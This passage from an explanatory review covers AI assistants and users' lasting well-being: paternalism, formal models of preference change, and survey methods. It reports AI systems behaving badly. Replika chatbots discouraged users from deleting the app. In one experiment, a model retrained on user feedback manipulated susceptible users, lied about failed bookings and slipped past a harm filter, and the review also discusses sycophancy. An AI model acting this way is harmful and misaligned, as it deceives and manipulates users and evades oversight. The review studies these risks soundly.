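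The main risk the paper describes is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to shape what a user wants or perceives in ways that raise a short-term measure, such as her ratings or the length of the conversation, but damage her well-being over time. For instance, chatbots from the companion app Replika have dissuaded users from deleting the app. The paper uses self-determination theory to describe what such a user loses, and it ties each of the theory's three needs to a dilemma within one person.

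The conflict between present and future selves concerns *competence*. A student who gets a finished essay from an AI system quickly feels she has coped. But competence also includes the ability to change one's behaviour and surroundings, and she gains none of that. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could add small barriers (friction) that discourage people from using AI where they would lose a skill. It could also offer evidence and sound arguments for a harder option if the user wants them.

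The boundary between self and system concerns *autonomy*. An assistant can help the student choose among forty possible essay topics. But people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so by spring the topic she considers her own choice may be whichever one the assistant mentioned first. Kirk and colleagues admit that it's hard to separate legitimate from undue influence in practice.

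*Relatedness* depends partly on the balance between artificial and human company. An assistant that answers patiently at midnight may ease a student's loneliness, but it may also replace the study group where she would have met people. Loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI system, so losing that human contact could make her lonelier and more reliant on the assistant.

The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, and its three needs are more useful for organising the dilemmas than for resolving them. The needs can also conflict. If the assistant refuses to write the essay to protect the student's competence, it restricts her autonomy, and self-determination theory offers no way to weigh one against the other.

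*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, turns this concern into a development goal. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that alignment work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A model can obey every safety rule and still serve people badly, as an assistant might by writing the student's essays all year. They propose building systems that actively support flourishing while staying safe. One of their measures of success is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while building that person's skills to do it alone later. Working through the outline and writing the essay for the student both produce an essay by morning, but only the first meets this measure.

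The paper also argues that users should set the goals themselves. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. This distinction is probably the paper's most useful addition, because it separates two products that could behave identically on a given night. However, the paper is a research agenda, and the existing tests of flourishing it reviews mostly score single answers. It doesn't show that a model trained this way leaves anyone better off.

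### What a good assistant owes her

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align a system with the standards appropriate to its social role. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a contractor ranks two replies by how helpful or truthful they are, she is judging whether each reply is good of its kind, not reporting what she wants for herself, and the model learns to approximate that standard.

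The strongest argument for using roles is that they give guidance where preferences give none. A person's preferences may be incomplete, change or conflict across situations, but people can still have a fair idea of how a good tutor or secretary would act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal general-purpose assistant that doesn't presume to know what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimise her life. It puts her underlying values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict, and it respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

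The standards should come from agreement among those affected. In the student's case, they include her teachers, who need to know what she can do, and classmates who write their own essays. These people might well agree that a tutoring app shouldn't produce finished coursework. For a general assistant, they might accept a looser rule, such as asking what the essay is for and refusing only if the course forbids such help. Different products could then properly give different replies to the same message.

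This solution depends on some agreement about what the role requires. Doctors and lawyers have had centuries to work out what they owe their clients, including when to refuse them. "Assistant" is a much vaguer job. It doesn't settle whether to treat the student's request as a good secretary would, by typing what she is given, or as a good tutor would, by declining to do the homework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they can't give a definitive standard and that society will have to decide on one. Even a settled role may fail to protect lasting interests, since a casino host can do the job perfectly while the guest loses her savings.

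### The goals she sets and later stands by

A person's lasting interests could be the goals she declares in a calm moment and still endorses afterwards. For example, a student tells an assistant in September that she wants to be able to write a good essay on her own by summer. When she asks for a finished essay in November, the assistant reminds her of this goal and offers to start on the outline. In June it asks whether she is glad it did. This approach may seem simpler because nobody has to choose a theory of well-being for her.

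The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for public policy in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge, such as a default or a reminder, steers people's choices without removing any options. They wrote that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objected that Thaler and Sunstein switched between two readings of this phrase, one that covers many cases but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism, and one that has more substance but applies to far fewer cases.

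Sunstein (2017) replied in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* by distinguishing between kinds of cases. Sometimes people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, like a heart patient who is grateful for text messages reminding him to take his pills. Sometimes they know they lack self-control, like a smoker who wants to quit and does so after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. The test works in both cases because people approve of the nudge before and after it.

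Sunstein's test works much less well when the nudge creates the preference. In one of his examples, an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with wider cover, she would have liked that one equally well, so either plan passes the test. The student could be in the same position. She might end the year able to write and proud of it with one assistant, but end it with more free time and wonder why anybody bothers to learn to write with another. Sunstein accepts that his test gives no unique answer here, and that somebody must then inquire into welfare directly or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. The test still excludes outcomes that people dislike afterwards.

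In a 2018 rejoinder, Sugden doubts that even the later approval is stable. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he stands to gain. Sugden supposes that shortly before surgery Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. The student's answer in June may likewise depend on whether the question mentions her grades or her writing.

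### The charge of paternalism

Each of these standards can give a developer grounds for withholding what the student asked for. The developer may be wrong about what is good for her, and a mistake in a general rule affects everyone who sends a similar request. Paternalism can also wrong a person even when the judgement behind it is correct. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch (2010) contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which exploits flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one thing over another. An assistant that explains why practice matters is persuading the student. If it instead gives her a thin draft so that she will have to finish it herself, and doesn't tell her, it is shaping her choice without giving her a chance to object.

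It is also unclear who has the standing to decide what counts as a person's lasting interest. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether it should be individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions, and who should answer for it when a system fails, but they leave both questions open. A company that earns more when people keep using its product would have a conflict of interest in making this decision.

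The usual defence is that the system only corrects mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein described bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. If an assistant gives the student what she would have chosen under those conditions, it seems to carry out her real wishes.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such wishes need not exist. They say this defence treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence of such an agent. Their main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit his true preference, so she imagines "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's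 feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts need not determine how much weight each deserves. If reasoning does not settle the question, he makes no mistake by taking the one in front, as Joe does, and the manager has no hidden preference to discover.

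Real choices can show the same gap. In a 1990 experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while others, choosing between a mug and cash, valued it at $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but this doesn't show which is mistaken. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. If two companies supply identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made an error, because the prices rank the options objectively. The student, however, is weighing sleep against skill, which looks more like choosing between cake and fruit.

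The argument also counts against treating the reflective system as the true self, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does. Even if people have a slow, reflective system, Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect its preferences to be complete and consistent. It may have evolved mainly to help when the faster system runs into difficulty.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues, against Infante and colleagues, that corrected preferences need no inner agent if rationality means, roughly, that a person's attitudes fit together. One could then ask which preferences would fit with the rest of what the student believes and wants, but there may be more than one answer. Infante and colleagues had already described such a case. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that two of his own preferences between gambles broke his theory's rules. He reversed one of them after redescribing the gambles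 as a numbered lottery, and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that another line of reflection might have led him to reverse the other. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) later acknowledged that Hausman, whom they had counted among the supporters of correcting preferences, does not fully endorse the approach.

Their criticism leaves room for a more modest practice that they call regularisation. A doctor who must decide for a patient may adjust the patient's inconsistent answers to fit a decision model, without claiming that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. An AI developer could correct ratings for known biases on the same terms. But the developer could then no longer tell the student that the corrected ratings show what she really wants, and would need another justification for acting on them.

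Consent is the obvious basis for letting an assistant act on a person's lasting interests. Sunstein accepts a mild paternalism, which he says usually concerns means and leaves ends to the person. He compares it to a satellite navigation device, which finds a better route than the driver would but goes where the driver chooses. Sugden replies that expert help that someone has chosen to hire isn't paternalism, or else every car mechanic and gardener would be a paternalist. Sugden meant this as a criticism, but it supports letting users opt in. If a student signs up for an assistant that will make her write her own essays, its refusal to write one for her is the service she asked for.

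Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want such a service. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden thinks the question has a very low threshold and nudges people towards yes by opening with the claim that many people have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900, with a "panic button" that shut them out for a fixed period. But app limits also meet his standard, and most people offered them in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment used them. Demand evidently varies with the activity and with how much help people get setting up the tool, so neither result is much evidence about students and essays.

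A right to override the guidance answers a different part of the charge, since the student can still get the finished essay if she insists. But if she can switch the guidance off with one tap, she will probably do so at midnight, when she most needs it. A one-day delay, like the one in the phone experiment, would leave the final decision with her but move it to a calmer moment. Opt-in is also limited, because Shirali's model suggests that the people with the shortest horizons are the least likely to opt in. The developer still has to choose a default for everyone who never opens the settings, but can make it visible and easy to change.

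### What psychology can settle

Psychologists can test whether a proposed need is widespread. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed about a thousand young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied reported higher well-being, even if they placed little value on the need. This is good evidence against the idea that autonomy matters only to Westerners, although it is correlational and relies on young people's reports about themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues cite larger international surveys in which social connection matters almost everywhere, while the trade-offs between goods vary with the setting.

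Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found that people tend to regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Roese and Summerville (2005) pooled earlier studies of Americans' biggest regrets and found that education ranked first. An assistant could fairly tell the student that many people later wish they had made more of their studies. But Roese and Summerville explained the ranking by opportunity, since people can nearly always go back to education and so keep thinking about what they might have done. If this explanation is right, the strength of a regret depends partly on how easily someone can imagine putting things right, so it is an unreliable measure of how much they lost.

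Findings like these can rule out some claims about a person's interests and make others more likely. An assistant that left most users lonelier and less capable would be hard to defend under any of the standards above, except possibly pleasure. But psychology can't determine how to weigh competence against a night's sleep, or whether the student's views at thirty have any authority over their views at nineteen. It also can't show that a need matters in itself, because a correlation between autonomy and life satisfaction is equally consistent with autonomy being valuable only for the satisfaction it brings.

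## When the system changes what its users want

An assistant that writes a student's essays all year may weaken her wish to write well. If its developer judges it by how satisfied she is at the end of the year, any satisfaction that comes from her lower standards will count as an improvement in the service.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing people's worries about their health raises satisfaction more than encouraging them to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her ratings don't reveal a problem because she is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome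 when she made the request.

### Preferences as part of the state

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The algorithm searches for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each action a can now alter both the outside world s and the person:

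(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The reward for a step becomes R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θ represents the person's preferences, so the same evening can score differently under different θ. This makes no difference if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which version of her preferences to use.

The paper also defines influence. A policy influences a person if her θ evolves differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her.

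### One shift, scored by four rules

Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening with a chatbot at 1. A developer compares two policies over twelve months, counting one typical evening per month. Under the first, the chatbot stays in the background, she sees her friends, and her values don't change. Under the second, the chatbot draws her into spending the evenings with it. For the first three months, she would still rather see her friends. After that, she values an evening with friends at 1 and an evening with the chatbot at 4.

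| Whose preferences count | No shift | Shift | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 12 × 3 = 36 | 12 × 1 = 12 | No shift |
| Her current ones each evening | 12 × 3 = 36 | 3 × 1 + 9 × 4 = 39 | Shift |
| Her final ones under each policy | 12 × 3 = 36 | 12 × 4 = 48 | Shift |
| Every version's, with a veto for each | 36 by the old values, 12 by the new | 12 by the old values, 48 by the new | No shift |

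Scoring each evening by her *current* preferences, on the grounds that she is the one living through it, can still reward the chatbot for changing them. She loses 2 points an evening for three months and then gains 1 point an evening, so the two policies are level after nine months and changing her preferences scores higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow this scoring rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

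The case for *final* preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. However, this rule scores a policy by preferences that the policy itself created. Even if the woman's values changed only in the last month, all twelve evenings with the chatbot would count as 4. Carroll and colleagues say ordinary RLHF is close to this rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it and can be won over by its flattery or air of authority. The match is loose, and they say it depends on simplifications.

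Both rules also assume that a 4 after the shift is worth more than a 3 before it. If the new value had been 2, the shift would have lost under both. It is hard to see how anyone could compare two versions of a person on a common scale precisely enough to tell whether that assumption is true.

Judging by *initial* preferences protects this woman. But if someone starts out preferring the chatbot and later begins to miss her friends, then under the same standard, the system should draw her back to the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", and periodic retraining may not fix it, since a person who is locked in may restate the same preference. The system can also overlook changes it did not cause. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this criticism of personalised assistants that target a user's currently inferred preferences while she and her society change.

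Initial preferences can even justify pushing a person into a change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He does, and he hates the life, but by the same rule the assistant should keep him in it.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy must be at least as good as doing nothing, as judged by *every* version of the person that could come about. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In the example, only doing nothing passes. But suppose the 3 stood for an evening of television and the 1 for an evening of violin practice, and after some months of lessons the person valued them at 1 and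 4. The numbers are the same, so the rule forbids the violin teacher as well as the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also observe that a new story around the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look desirable, so the formal structure alone can't identify the right rule.

They examine four more rules. One scores events by the preferences the person would have had without the system, and another forbids any departure from those preferences. Under both, the system forgoes helping her develop further than she would have alone. A third optimises only one step ahead, which removes the incentive for slow manipulation but favours clickbait, because users lose trust only later. The fourth relies on a single privileged set of preferences, such as informed ones. Somebody has to choose that set, and Derek's case shows that even a system that pursues it faithfully can turn a person against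 those preferences. All eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### What happens when models learn from their users

In 2024, the danger of training chatbots on their users' feedback was still mostly theoretical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested it with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from other language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. When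 users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from hints about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, so an average over all users would have shown almost no harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either.

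The remedies worked poorly. Safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

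The researchers wrote the susceptible users' approval into the simulation, so the 2% is an assumption and doesn't measure how common such people are. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can exploit people's existing preferences than that it can change them over months.

Evidence from real users has since confirmed part of this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on the "Love" reactions that people gave to its messages. Users had often reacted this way to affectionate goodbyes, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a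 conversation, where pleasantries are common. The chatbot's developers decided that models of user signals were too easy to exploit as a direct training target, so they used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. OpenAI, whose withdrawn GPT-4o update had used a similar signal, said that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

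*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, employs two of the researchers. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really her own, or actions at odds with her values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than usual. This could mean that momentary approval is a bad training signal, or that many people like to defer. None of these studies shows a deployed model singling out susceptible people as the model in the simulation did.

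There is now also experimental evidence that using a chatbot changes what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By the end, those with the warmer versions were about 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future than those with the colder ones. In a parallel experiment, a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. A developer who surveyed the participants only at the end would have found more demand for companionship and might have designed the chatbot to offer more of it, even though the chatbot had created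 some of that demand.

### Constructive alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that systems inevitably influence preferences and that much of this influence is ordinary. They object that Carroll and colleagues' veto rule would usually recommend inaction. They propose a system that tries to raise the person's estimated well-being over a whole course of events, within five limits on how it may change her.

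| Limit | Condition, in outline | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time, stays below a set level | The chatbot shouldn't feed an urge that undermines her commitment to her friends |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction, looking back from the end, stays below a set level | She shouldn't wish the year had gone differently |
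| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | The move from 3 and 1 to 1 and 4 may be too large |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, on average | The chatbot mustn't lead her to believe wrongly that her friends find her dull |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | It should help to keep the friendships going |

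The limits have to work together because some are weak alone. A woman who has come to prefer the chatbot will probably endorse the year that changed her, so her endorsement has the same problem as her final preferences. A system could also achieve inner coherence by wearing down her commitment to her friends until nothing she wanted conflicted with using the chatbot.

Much therefore depends on bounded influence. At each time t, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

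Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The sum of these distances must stay within a budget B, and each must stay below a maximum δ. If the distance is the sum of the changes in her two values, the shift from 3 and 1 to 1 and 4 measures 2 + 3 = 5, and nine months of it uses 45 points of the budget. A lasting change adds to the sum every month, so over a long enough period even a new taste for jazz would exceed any fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, however slowly it opens. A developer who averaged preferences across users would record a 5-point shift in 2% of users as 0.1, which could hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced.

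The baseline matters as much as the formula. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, which could make the violin teacher acceptable. They present the scheme as a sketch for others to develop and haven't tested it on people. They leave open how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Unlike the veto rule, the scheme allows for degrees of influence, but someone still has to judge how much is too much.

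### Learning, dependence and resignation

Psychologists don't regard a change in preferences as suspicious in itself. The research that Kanwal and Tran review shows that people's priorities shift with age and that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. Users would therefore drift somewhat towards the chatbot even if it weren't designed to manipulate them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgements vary over time, argues that developers need to know how a change came about before deciding whether a model should follow it. A judgement that has become better formed should count, but one made without weighing the available information may not.

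One test is whether the new preference depends on a false belief. If the woman avoids her friends because she wrongly thinks they find her dull, she should want to see them again once she learns the truth. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that correcting students' mistaken ideas about education changed their educational preferences. But this test misses influence that doesn't involve any claims. A companion that is available at any hour and never disagrees can change what a person wants without telling her anything false.

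Psychologists also distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, and dependence can develop when wanting grows as liking falls. In the British trial, people found the warmer chatbots less engaging over time but grew sadder about conversations ending. Using each participant's ratings over the month, Kirk and colleagues classed 45.2% as both liking and wanting the chatbot more, and 23.0% as wanting it more while liking it less. They estimated that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one additional person to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

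This is probably the most useful of the tests, because a developer can apply it without choosing a theory of the good life. It still needs care, because human friendships also lose their novelty while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues point this out, so they checked whether participants felt better understood over time. Participants felt less understood, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. Someone learning the violin may also enjoy it less in her second month than in her first, and a four-week study would be too short to distinguish her from someone becoming dependent.

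Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether a person's judgements and actions fit her own deeper values. They don't count every lost skill or act of deference as harm, and give the example of someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me". Regret like this is good evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret proves little, since Alice never regrets her fast food. The test also assumes that a person's values exist apart from the conversation. Kanwal and Tran hold that people partly construct their values through interaction. If so, there may be no earlier, truer set of values to compare with.

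Adaptive preferences, which people have scaled down to fit what they can get, are the hardest case. The fox in the fable forms one when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The woman may have formed one too. Her liking for the chatbot rose from 1 to 4, but the value she puts on evenings with friends also fell from 3 to 1, perhaps because they stopped inviting her after she had refused for months. A developer who goes by her final preferences would count any such resignation as satisfaction.

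Adaptive preferences also undermine any rule that judges a system against how the user's life would have gone without it. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship showing how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and speaking up for themselves. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. For example, a man who lost his friends years ago may have stopped wanting company. An assistant that respects his preferences will leave him alone or keep him company itself, while one that urges him to join a club is trying to change what he wants. Many people would favour the club, but people also adapt sensibly to what they can't have, and he may have come to like his solitude. Calling his preference adaptive therefore doesn't by itself justify overriding it.

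## Measuring well-being across a user population

A man who has given up wanting company may truthfully report that he is satisfied with his life. If a chatbot had brought many of its users to that point, their satisfaction ratings wouldn't show it. The developer would have to measure more than satisfaction, in enough people to detect small changes and for long enough to detect slow ones.

### From a concept to a number

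Survey researchers begin by deciding what they want to measure, which they call the construct. Loneliness, for example, is the feeling of having less or worse company than one wants, while isolation is a lack of contact. A user may be isolated without being lonely, so a developer should ask both how users feel and how many people they saw last week. Users' feelings can also be a poor guide to how much control they have. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that platform controls that do nothing may still make users more satisfied.

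The next step is to write the questions, called items. A short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Hughes, Waite and colleagues published in 2004 for large surveys, has three. Respondents report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. No item contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Surveys usually measure life satisfaction with a single question. In 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics began asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" in a survey that reached 200,000 adults a year (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, 2012). People answer from 0 to 10.

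In a pilot, researchers ask a few dozen people to think aloud as they answer the survey questions. One person may take "nowadays" to mean this week, and another to mean since her divorce. Someone who uses a companion app may ask whether the chatbot counts as companionship.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. For a scale with k items whose average correlation with each other is r, researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is

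α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three items that correlate at 0.46 give an alpha of 0.72, the figure Hughes and colleagues reported. Twenty items with the same correlation would give 0.94, but few users would answer twenty questions about loneliness every month. Alpha can't be computed for a single question, so researchers ask it again after a week or two and treat any difference in the answers as noise, although some of it may be real change.

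A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also test its validity. They check whether the short loneliness scale agrees with longer ones, whether recently widowed people score higher on it, and whether it adds information that a depression scale doesn't provide. A developer also needs the scale to respond to change. A user who already has the lowest loneliness score, 3, can't report becoming less lonely, and one who rates her life at 10 can't report an improvement. In *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017) tried to leave more room for high ratings by labelling the top of the scale as the highest level a person can imagine in anyone's life, but they had not yet established how well this works.

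### Whether a score means the same in every group

Two groups may understand an item differently, and then a gap between their scores needn't be a gap in loneliness. A common statistical model writes a person's answer x to an item as

x = τ + λη + ε

where η is how lonely she is, λ is how strongly the item responds to loneliness, τ is the answer that a person at η = 0 gives on average, and ε is noise. Measurement invariance means that these relations are the same in every group. Researchers check first that the items form a single scale in each group, then that the λs match, and then that the τs match. They need the last condition to compare average scores.

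Suppose heavy users of a companion app start to count the chatbot as company, and so score 0.3 points lower on the first item than other equally lonely people. If total scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the app will seem to have reduced loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations. Randomly assigning people to the app doesn't remove this error, because only those who get the app reinterpret the question. Researchers could drop the item, let its intercept (τ) differ between the groups, or ask about the companionship of other people. But no statistical test can settle whether a chatbot's company relieves loneliness or only changes the answer, because that depends partly on what loneliness is.

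Translation raises the same problem. Researchers commonly have one person translate a scale and another translate it back, then compare the result with the original, but people in different countries can still interpret matching words differently. With the life-satisfaction question, researchers can't detect this by comparing a group's answers across items, because there is only one item.

### Ways of collecting the answers

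| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single survey | How lonely heavy and light users are at one date | Whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first |
| Panel that asks the same people every month or so | Change in each person, and the order of events | People who leave, and ups and downs between surveys |
| Experience sampling, with several short prompts a day | Feelings as they occur, before memory alters them | A person's view of her life as a whole, and the moments when she ignores her phone |
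| Behavioural traces, such as conversation logs | What people do, in large numbers and with no effort from them | What they feel, and what they do elsewhere |
| Long interviews | Reasons, and effects that nobody thought to ask about | How common those effects are |

Prompting people five times a day for two weeks produces up to 70 reports from each person. A researcher can then compare a user's mood in the hour after a chatbot conversation with their mood at other times. But users may open the chatbot because they feel low, so the researcher also needs to know their mood beforehand or, better, run an experiment that varies their access at random. Users may also feel better for an hour after each conversation and still grow lonelier over the year, so a developer would also need a panel survey that follows the same users over time.

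Companies already have logs, and language models can now read them in bulk. In a tool called Anthropic Insights, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. *Clio*, Anthropic's paper on a similar tool, reports that automated analysis reconstructed the topics in a synthetic dataset with 94% accuracy. But it's easier to recognise a topic than to tell from a conversation whether somebody is lonely. Samples of conversations also reveal little about how a person changes over time. In a study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic had no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any main category. This helped to rule out a few heavy users driving the results, but it left almost no repeat conversations from the same person to compare.

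### Interviewing 80,508 users

Studies based on long interviews used to have small samples because someone had to conduct and read each interview. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic used an interviewer built on Claude to remove that limit. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to participate, and 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages did. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the results.

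The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on the answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts, assigning each person one main wish and every worry they had raised. The most common wish, at 18.8%, was for AI to take over routine tasks so that people could do better work. Many others also began with productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they talked about their lives outside work, such as automating emails to spend more time with family. A one-question survey would have recorded only the wish for efficiency. But the follow-up may also have shaped some answers, since people asked for the hope behind a wish may come up with one that sounds better than saving time.

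Interviews can also connect events that a scale would record separately or not at all. One South Korean user talked to Claude more after a friendship became strained, and later called this a stupid choice because it had ended the friendship. The loneliness scale might show a higher score for this person, but not the reason for it. Across the interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A single rating of their attitude to AI would average the two feelings into a nearly neutral score.

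The sample of 80,508 users was large, but its members chose to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before worries. People who had given up on Claude in disappointment were unlikely to be included. Of those interviewed, 81% said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they wanted. If the sample were random, the margin of error on that figure would be about a third of a percentage point. But if half of all users had benefited, and those users were twice as likely as the rest to accept the invitation, 67% of participants would report a benefit, however many took part.

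The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight the answers. If young men make up 30% of users but 45% of respondents, each young man's answer is given a weight of two thirds. This works only for characteristics that the company knows for both its respondents and its users as a whole, which rules out enthusiasm for AI because account records don't include it.

Open interviews are also limited by what each person happens to mention. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) notes that people weren't asked directly about many of the things Claude later inferred from their answers. About 42% gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. Similarly, 6% described emotional support when asked how AI had helped, but this isn't an estimate of how many users receive it.

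The interviews are much better evidence of what a questionnaire should include. East Asian users were the most likely to mention financial independence (15%), and they often connected it with caring for their parents. A scale that treated money as a matter of personal freedom would give misleading results for them. East Asian users also worried less than others about governance and surveillance, and more about losing their ability to think and their sense of meaning. North America and Western Europe supplied nearly half the interviews and sub-Saharan Africa only about 2,000, so the worldwide percentages mostly reflect richer countries. Comparisons between regions also assume that Claude classifies transcripts equally well in every language, so measurement invariance matters for the classifier too.

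### When the same life gets a different number

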